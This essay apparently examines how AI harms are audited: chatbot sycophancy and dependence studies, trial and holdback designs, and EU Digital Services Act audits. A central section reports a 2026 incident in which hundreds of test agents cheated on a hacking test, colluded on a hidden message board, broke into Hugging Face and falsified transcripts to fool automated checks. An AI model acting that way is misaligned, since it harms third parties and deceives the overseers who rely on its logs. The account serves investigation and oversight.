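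After many users protested the loss of GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who called it a companion or a substitute for a therapist. But the protests are a poor measure of dependence, because *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that people also objected to losing a tool they had built their work around and to having no choice. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT and did so on 13 February, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

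Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that their case is going before a jury. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a newer suit by a man with bipolar disorder. Eight US states are also suing over how ChatGPT earns trust and treats vulnerable people, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. A court judging these claims has to consider whether the chatbot caused the harm, which is also the hardest thing for an auditor to measure.

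### Sampling conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, Anthropic's summarising tool, to look for early signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

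A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild distortion of reality, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.

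Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The severe rates are less certain than the sample size suggests. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart, so overrated moderate cases could easily inflate the severe count. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message the AI wrote and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider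 these rates a likely lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But a false-positive rate of 0.05% could produce the entire 0.048% figure.

Sampling shows where problems are concentrated and partly how they develop. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, the distortion usually grew during the conversation, as the user sought validation, got it and built on it. But the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow any user across conversations.

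Sampling also cannot show what caused a change. Disempowerment potential in user-rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

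### From a rate to a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per user and per message. Platformer multiplied the weekly user rates by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to estimate the number of people affected. For psychosis or mania, a rate of 0.07% gives 560,000 people a week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
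|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message rates look far more reassuring than the user rates only because they divide by a much larger number. For suicide, the message rate also counts both explicit and implicit signs, while the user rate counts only explicit ones. OpenAI warns that the categories overlap, that it accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially.

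A rate per conversation doesn't show how troubling conversations are distributed among users. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each in a week. If ten people have one troubling conversation each, the rate is 0.1% of conversations and 1% of users. If one person has all ten, the rate is still 0.1% of conversations but only 0.1% of users, and that person may be in much greater danger. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, but for the same reason, nobody can convert that estimate into a number of people.

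The period also matters. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent each week, the share affected over a year could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they are different people each week. Long-lasting distress in a small group requires different safeguards from brief crises in a large one, so an auditor should ask for the share of users flagged in several separate weeks as well as the share flagged in any one week.

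Some people in any large population are in crisis, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot, so these rates don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI also estimates that its 2025 updates led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, but this doesn't show whether users fared any better.

### Trials that follow people for weeks

Researchers can learn more about what causes harm by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional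 dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so this comparison wasn't randomised. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, the voice groups ended up slightly less dependent than the text group, by 0.07 and 0.11 points on a five-point scale. That adjustment weakens the comparison because the assigned mode affected how long people chatted, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Average loneliness fell during the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain the change.

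Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a feature closer to sycophancy in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

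At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and a stronger wish for AI companionship. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, and the intervals rule out average effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

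These results support the last step of the loop, in which a product changes what its users want. They also suggest that a test based on first impressions will overrate a warm chatbot. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off.

Researchers can learn little about rare crises from trials of this size. If 0.07% of participants showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as among ChatGPT's users, a trial of 2,028 people would include one or two. To detect a doubling of that rate reliably, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group. Participants also used the chatbots lightly. The heaviest user in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged 28 minutes a day, while some people in the news reports spent many hours.

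### Whether distressed people seek out chatbots

People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely or unwell, which would produce a correlation between heavy use and distress even if chatbots did no harm. Measuring users' loneliness and distress at the start of a study only partly solves this problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and chat more, which would make it look as if the chatting had caused the loneliness.

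*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Two surveys establish the order of events better than one, but an outside event could still have affected both use and well-being. Between surveys, the researchers also changed their question about why people used the service, which makes it harder to identify who kept using it for companionship.

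Random assignment addresses the objection by spreading distressed people across the groups. Kirk and colleagues therefore have good evidence that warmth increases attachment, but their trial doesn't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. Studies with other comparison groups have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion improved more than those who weren't. In another study, daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

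A company could test the effect of heavy use by randomising a nudge to use the product less. ChatGPT already suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI could show those reminders to a random half of heavy users, then compare use and loneliness between the two halves, including users who ignored the reminders. If the reminders reduced both use and loneliness, that would be evidence that heavy use contributes to loneliness.

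The objection also doesn't clear a product of blame, because if chatbots attract people in distress, their effect on those people matters more. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. A trial of 2,000 people would include 100 to 300 of them. That is enough to check for large changes in dependence or mood in that group, but too few to check for crises.

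### Holding back an update

A company can run a much larger experiment by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months after an update. Keeping 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users on the old version would give a comparison group of 8 million, easily enough to detect a change in rare signs of crisis. As in the trials, a lasting difference between the groups is strong evidence that the update caused it, but these are real users who chat as much as they like.

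OpenAI's A/B test of HH had this basic design but measured the wrong outcomes. It correctly showed that people liked HH and came back more often. But people return to a product when they depend on it as well as when it is useful, so the company could not tell from the return rate whether users were better off. To find out, the company would have needed to survey both groups about loneliness, sleep and time with other people, and to count how many users in each showed signs of crisis over several weeks.

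More flagged messages after an update might not mean more distress, since people may simply confide more in a warmer chatbot. Surveys can help distinguish the two explanations. A holdback, which keeps some users on the old version, measures only the difference between the two versions, so it would miss any harm they both cause. The company also has to keep counting users who leave in their original group, because the people an update hurts most may be among the first to go.

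These experiments also have an ethical limit. A company that suspects an update of causing harm can't leave people on it just to get a more precise estimate, so it should decide in advance what result would end the experiment. If the update is a safety improvement, holding it back leaves some users less protected. In that case, the company can give it to everyone over a few weeks in random order, and compare those who already have it with those still waiting.

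The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have been a good opportunity to use this kind of random order. Once paying users could choose to go back to GPT-4o, the people using it were those who had wanted it most. Comparing them with GPT-5's users would bring back the problem that different people seek out different chatbots.

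## Investigating an incident that involved hundreds of agents

A company has to plan a trial or a holdback before it knows whether there will be harm, but an auditor investigating an incident afterward has to work with whatever records the company kept. Three outside researchers did this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They were not part of a public product, so the incident doesn't show how often ChatGPT or any other product does harm. But an auditor could use much the same methods to investigate agents that work for customers.

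### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them left messages for one another on a shared internal service. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

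The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible as set, and the agents that looked for help usually had one of these. They soon found a shortcut to the hidden data. But they had read the test's published description and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject the shortcut. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the shortcut alone would have earned a pass.

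Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had named OpenAI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' activity, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

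People in the industry then pressed for details. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report and also gave outsiders access.

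### Seven agreed questions

On 28 July the nonprofit METR published guidance on how outsiders could investigate a model's tendencies after an incident. The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six closely resemble questions in the guidance, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is about the test itself. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits.

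| Question | Answer | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not mean to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model | OpenAI described the research model and withheld some details |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To use only the specified flaw | Agents later took orders from one another as well |
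| What happened, in what order? | A message board on 8 July, stolen credentials on 10 July, the main attack on 11 and 12 July | The investigators had to estimate most of the times |
| How did the agents reason? | Many wrote that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, to learn about the scorer or help other agents | AI analysts did most of the reading |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | A few stronger cases could have escaped the search |
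| Did they work together? | Yes, by dividing up work and sharing results | It is hard to tell how much the coordination helped them |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat | Nobody reran the test without those tasks |

### Six days on site

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six, over three visits.

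| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 at first, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but doubt about how well they had coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A nearly complete record of who wrote what, and the discovery of falsified transcripts |

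Agents had split large files into pieces, so the 1.2 million entries came to about 6,000 identified files and 63,000 separate messages, plus some that the investigators could not classify. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The investigators used about $400,000 of credits on the analysis. OpenAI also let them process ten times as much text per minute.

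They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face, so the transcripts could show what some of the attackers did but not what share of the agents attacked. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which attackers were left out.

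On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data but were willing to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because it would have needed much more time to assemble the full set.

### Measuring what was missing

During the visit of 5–6 August, the investigators measured how much was missing from the 285 transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst traced only three of them to an agent. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced six. The coverage estimate from these 15 messages is therefore 20% or 40%, depending on how thorough the search is.

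OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those to agents in the set of transcripts. A search can miss an agent that is in the set, so the true share was probably about 30%. A report based on those transcripts would have left out the agents that wrote about 70% of the messages about the attack.

For the last visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It selected every ExploitGym transcript by either of the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. There were 1,196 of these, or about 1,300 including the earlier ones. An outsider can see what this rule leaves out, which is hard to do with a list of suspicious keywords.

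The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. For six more, they found an agent that had probably written the message or started a script that did, and for one they found nothing. If authors outside the set had written 4.7% of all messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one such message about 5% of the time. The sample therefore supports coverage of at least 95%. Wijk and colleagues write "well over 95%", which is slightly more than this sample alone supports.

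The record of actions is less complete than the list of agents. Resets of the agents' virtual machines had erased parts of many transcripts, and other transcripts seem to end too early. In a sample of 100 actions, seven were untraced, which is consistent with a true gap of about 3% to 14%. The investigators estimated their coverage at a bit over 90%. They used a separate method to estimate that the resets had erased 3% to 4% of the activity.

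Tracing messages on the board can't reveal agents that communicated elsewhere, as some did, and will rarely reveal agents that read the board but hardly wrote on it. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the shared service, but the investigators did not check this figure carefully. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, when the agents with administrator access had the most control.

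The wider set of data changed the investigators' understanding of the incident as well as their numbers. They had taken the word PHASEONE, which appeared all over the board, for a stage in some joint project, but it was actually the name of an agent that was directing much of the work. Once they could see who had written and read each message, they could also follow particular projects from one agent to the next, including an effort to falsify transcripts.

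### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts had a reason to change them. At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries in which the recorded command or its result is false. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print the word REAL, but the transcript shows SPOOFTEST instead.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. That is partly reassuring, but obvious fakes are also the easiest to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had moved on to serious falsification, there would probably be some cases in between, and they found none. They also found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries by 13 July. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither rules out a few well-hidden cases.

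The true share is probably above 7%, because the search that found the 96 transcripts missed at least one falsification that the investigators already knew about, by the agent that had started the message board. Investigators can test any search of this kind against known cases, and if it misses some, its count is only a minimum.

An auditor can also compare a transcript with records that the agent had less chance to change. An agent that falsified its transcript would still leave messages on the board and traces of its commands on the servers it attacked. Several of these records exist for the main events, such as the first command on a Hugging Face server, but the transcript is the only record of an agent's private reasoning. The investigators searched for agents that planned to manipulate their written reasoning and found no evidence of any.

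### AI analysts that took the agents' side

Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, including 12 searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked those pages by reading selected passages from the transcripts.

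The analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked another analyst, using the same model, to review the case. It made the error worse by replying that the write-up may have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

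GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Having another company's model reread a sample would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would have to let that model see its agents' reasoning.

Classifier errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Wrongly flagging 5% of the 600 or so agents that did not attack Hugging Face would add only about 30 to the count of 700 that did. But a search for agents that considered alerting a human flagged ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted one. A few missed cases could change that finding considerably.

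The most helpful checks compared the AI analysts' work with something outside it. For example, the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated the time of each action from moments when an agent had seen the real time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 of these known times, one by one, and predicting each from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is less informative about long stretches without any. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of those times.

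Searching for the same thing in different ways also helped. A later search for tampering found the falsified entries that a general search for deception had missed. A search for deleted messages found a channel that the search for hidden communication had missed.

### Comparing the three accounts

Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July, before the outside investigation began. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face reconstructed from the attackers' logs on a code sandbox, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link page that quotes it. Of these actions, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging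 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The accounts agree on the main course of events. OpenAI's technical report puts the first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues put it at around 16:00. Activity on the message board also peaked that day. The accounts are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The outside investigators relied on the two companies for some technical details, and OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report.

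Hugging Face describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent", while the other two accounts describe hundreds of agents. A victim's records can show which commands ran on its servers, but not necessarily how many agents sent them or why.

The other differences are between OpenAI's account and the outside investigators'. A minor one is the number of Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July that someone had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI counts 14, and the investigators mention two.

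The investigators also think most agents cared more about the scorer than about finding or stealing the solutions to their tasks, which is the motive OpenAI's technical report describes. Their AI analysts sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check this carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's summary is closer to their view, since it describes agents that kept attacking because of the imagined scorer days after they had found the right answer. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is worried about how it will look.

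Their most important disagreement is about the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The outside investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different set of logs, but OpenAI doesn't explain this. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. OpenAI relies on monitors to catch misbehaving agents, so it should be able to settle this by checking whether the 96 falsified transcripts look the same in its monitoring system.

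### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed to leave out how well the safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised other systems, and how OpenAI had responded. Three topics from METR's guidance are also missing: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it.

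The public has only OpenAI's account of most of these topics. The company has been fairly open, and some of its disclosures are unflattering. Agents began leaving messages for one another during training on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed this kind of activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and restarted the tests. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. An outsider who could interview those staff and read their messages might learn why the information did not reach the people who restarted the tests.

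OpenAI gives several causes. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. The company then searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. Probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on, and in some cases training had rewarded the behaviour. This is plausible evidence that training played a part, but confirming this would require training a comparable model without those rewards.

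OpenAI's claims about safeguards are harder to assess. During these tests, it did not run the monitors that read agents' reasoning. It reports that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely and used what it learned to improve the monitoring behind its review of past runs. If the current monitors benefited in the same way, their success on this incident doesn't show how well they would detect a different one. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the current monitors would have raised.

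OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own timeline casts some doubt on this, because agents had used improvised message boards in training for weeks. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models involved generally tended to create such boards. Answering METR's question about a wider pattern would have tested OpenAI's claim directly.

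The limits on what the investigators could publish are another reason for caution. OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond a description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. Any investigation that depends on a company's goodwill will also face pressure to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

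They reply that they stand by their substantive conclusions on the seven questions. They also state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out in the text. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, as in METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report. But the statement can't make up for the restricted scope, because it covers only the questions they were allowed to ask.

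### Steps for another investigation

Another investigator could reuse much of this method, provided the company has kept the right records.

1. Copy the evidence before anyone repairs the system. OpenAI reports that it saved the storage of the old service when it rebuilt it in early July, but the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and none of the messages from the ten days before it. A company should keep dated copies in a place that its agents can't reach.

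2. Agree in writing on the questions, the dates and the right to publish, and list the topics left out. To answer questions about safeguards, an investigator also needs a log of every alert, who saw it and what they decided, along with the settings of each run, including which monitors were on.

3. Select transcripts by a simple rule that covers every agent that could have taken part. The company needs a full list of the runs it launched, so that the investigator can tell whether any are missing, and complete transcripts that survive a reset of the agent's machine.

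4. Draw random events from a separate record and trace them back to the transcripts. At OpenAI this took long searches. If the company gives each agent its own credentials and logs them with every message, the investigator can simply look up the author.

5. Put the events in order. This is easy if the company records the time of every action, which OpenAI's transcripts did not include.

6. Let AI analysts find passages, but have people read the ones that support important conclusions, and test each search on cases already known. The investigator needs enough computing capacity for this, and permission to analyse material about hacking. At first, OpenAI's own misuse filters got in the way of the analysis.

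7. Rerun the important moments with small changes, as Anthropic did after its own incidents, to find out what caused the behaviour. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not do this, because the company had encrypted the research model and locked it away, even from its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution in July. For later tests, a company could keep such a model in a sealed system, together with the exact instructions and tools from each run, and let investigators use it there.

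## What existing laws require auditors to examine

The outside investigators at OpenAI saw only what the company agreed to show them, because they had no legal right to anything more. The European Union and three US states now have laws that require some AI companies to assess their risks, report incidents or pay for an independent audit. Of these laws, only the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced published audits so far. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for social networks, online shops and search engines, but its audits are the best evidence of what happens when companies have to hire an auditor.

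### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA places its strictest duties on very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates and supervises these services, while national authorities deal with smaller ones (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

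Under Article 34 of the Act, a company must assess at least once a year the *systemic risks* that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. According to the European Ombudsman, these risks include illegal content, disinformation and harm to elections, fundamental rights and minors. The company must also assess any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it. Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires it to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met its duties under the Act.

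The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the rule that any opinion other than "positive" must include specific recommendations and a timetable. The company must then follow the recommendations or explain in writing why it won't. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which in financial auditing means high but not absolute confidence. The Commission receives the full report, and the public gets a version without the confidential parts.

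On paper this is a system-level audit, since it covers the recommendation software, the moderators, the advertising and how people use the service. The duty to assess new features matters most for AI. X is a designated platform, and its one-click picture editing with Grok looks like the kind of feature the duty was meant to cover. An auditor could ask X for the assessment it made before the December 2025 launch and, if there was none, report that as a finding.

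### What the published audits concluded

The first round of audits, published at the end of 2024, covered 19 services. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of them. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. Two smaller firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI, audited X and Wikipedia respectively.

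The overall results look terrible. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, which covered 23 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat was "positive with comments", and only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, was fully positive. (KPMG treats Facebook and Instagram separately.) But the results for individual duties look quite good:

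| Opinion on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Both sets of results can be true because failing a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. A reader therefore learns very little from an overall "negative", which could result from a late transparency report or a failure to protect children.

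Some of what KPMG (2026) calls a steady improvement between the rounds may result from how the opinions were counted. The three shares add up to 100% in both rounds, so they exclude duties on which an auditor declined to give an opinion. If one auditor gives a company a negative opinion and the next declines to give any, as happened at X, the negative share falls even if the company has changed nothing.

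### The auditor that X replaced

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round audit reports for their opinions on Articles 34 and 35, which cover systemic risk. Most of the opinions were positive, sometimes with comments. Auditors withheld their opinions on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the Commission was investigating. Only X received any negative opinions.

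FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation software, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for assessing this policy only as a safeguard, because FTI thought it could also add to the risk.

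X declined to follow the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating the same duties and might disagree with FTI. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. The DSA allows a company to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it, to keep auditors independent. But of the 19 companies that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

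BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group says it advises withholding opinions because the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

The stated reason isn't very convincing, because every auditor works without some of the evidence. An auditor can report its findings, the evidence for them, and the assumptions behind its conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits. FTI gave its opinions despite the Commission's investigation. If other auditors keep declining to give opinions, the public will get no independent opinion on the services the Commission is most worried about.

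### Checking documents instead of products

Albert's other main criticism is that auditors mostly checked paperwork. They looked at whether a company had a documented process for assessing risk and had linked each risk to a safeguard. For AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own assessment, but did not say whether any feature already launched had needed one.

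In fairness to the auditors, Articles 34 and 35 are new and open-ended, with no settled benchmark for how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor would have had to invent one to give a firm opinion. But *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found a similar weakness where the law is much clearer. It examined first-round audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how the auditors checked whether users could get recommendations that weren't based on profiling. An auditor can test that directly by switching profiling off on test accounts and seeing whether the recommendations still follow each account's history. The study found inconsistent methods and no advanced testing of the algorithms.

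The companies' risk assessments, which the auditors check, may not be improving either. Arning reports in *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'* that two civil-society groups found no relevant progress between the first and second rounds. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the third round is now out. In this round, auditors must also check the commitments of companies that signed a code of conduct on disinformation.

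A negative audit does not automatically lead to a penalty. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but it must first make its own legal findings. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and poor advertising transparency. By then, its investigation of how X handled systemic risk had been open for two years without a decision.

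### ChatGPT under the same law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*), so the first audit of ChatGPT is still to come.

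That audit could cover much of what pre-release tests leave out. Article 34 covers serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being, so OpenAI should have to assess whether months of flattering replies can make people dependent or feed their delusions. An auditor could then ask for the share of users flagged in several separate weeks, or the results of an experiment that held an update back from some users.

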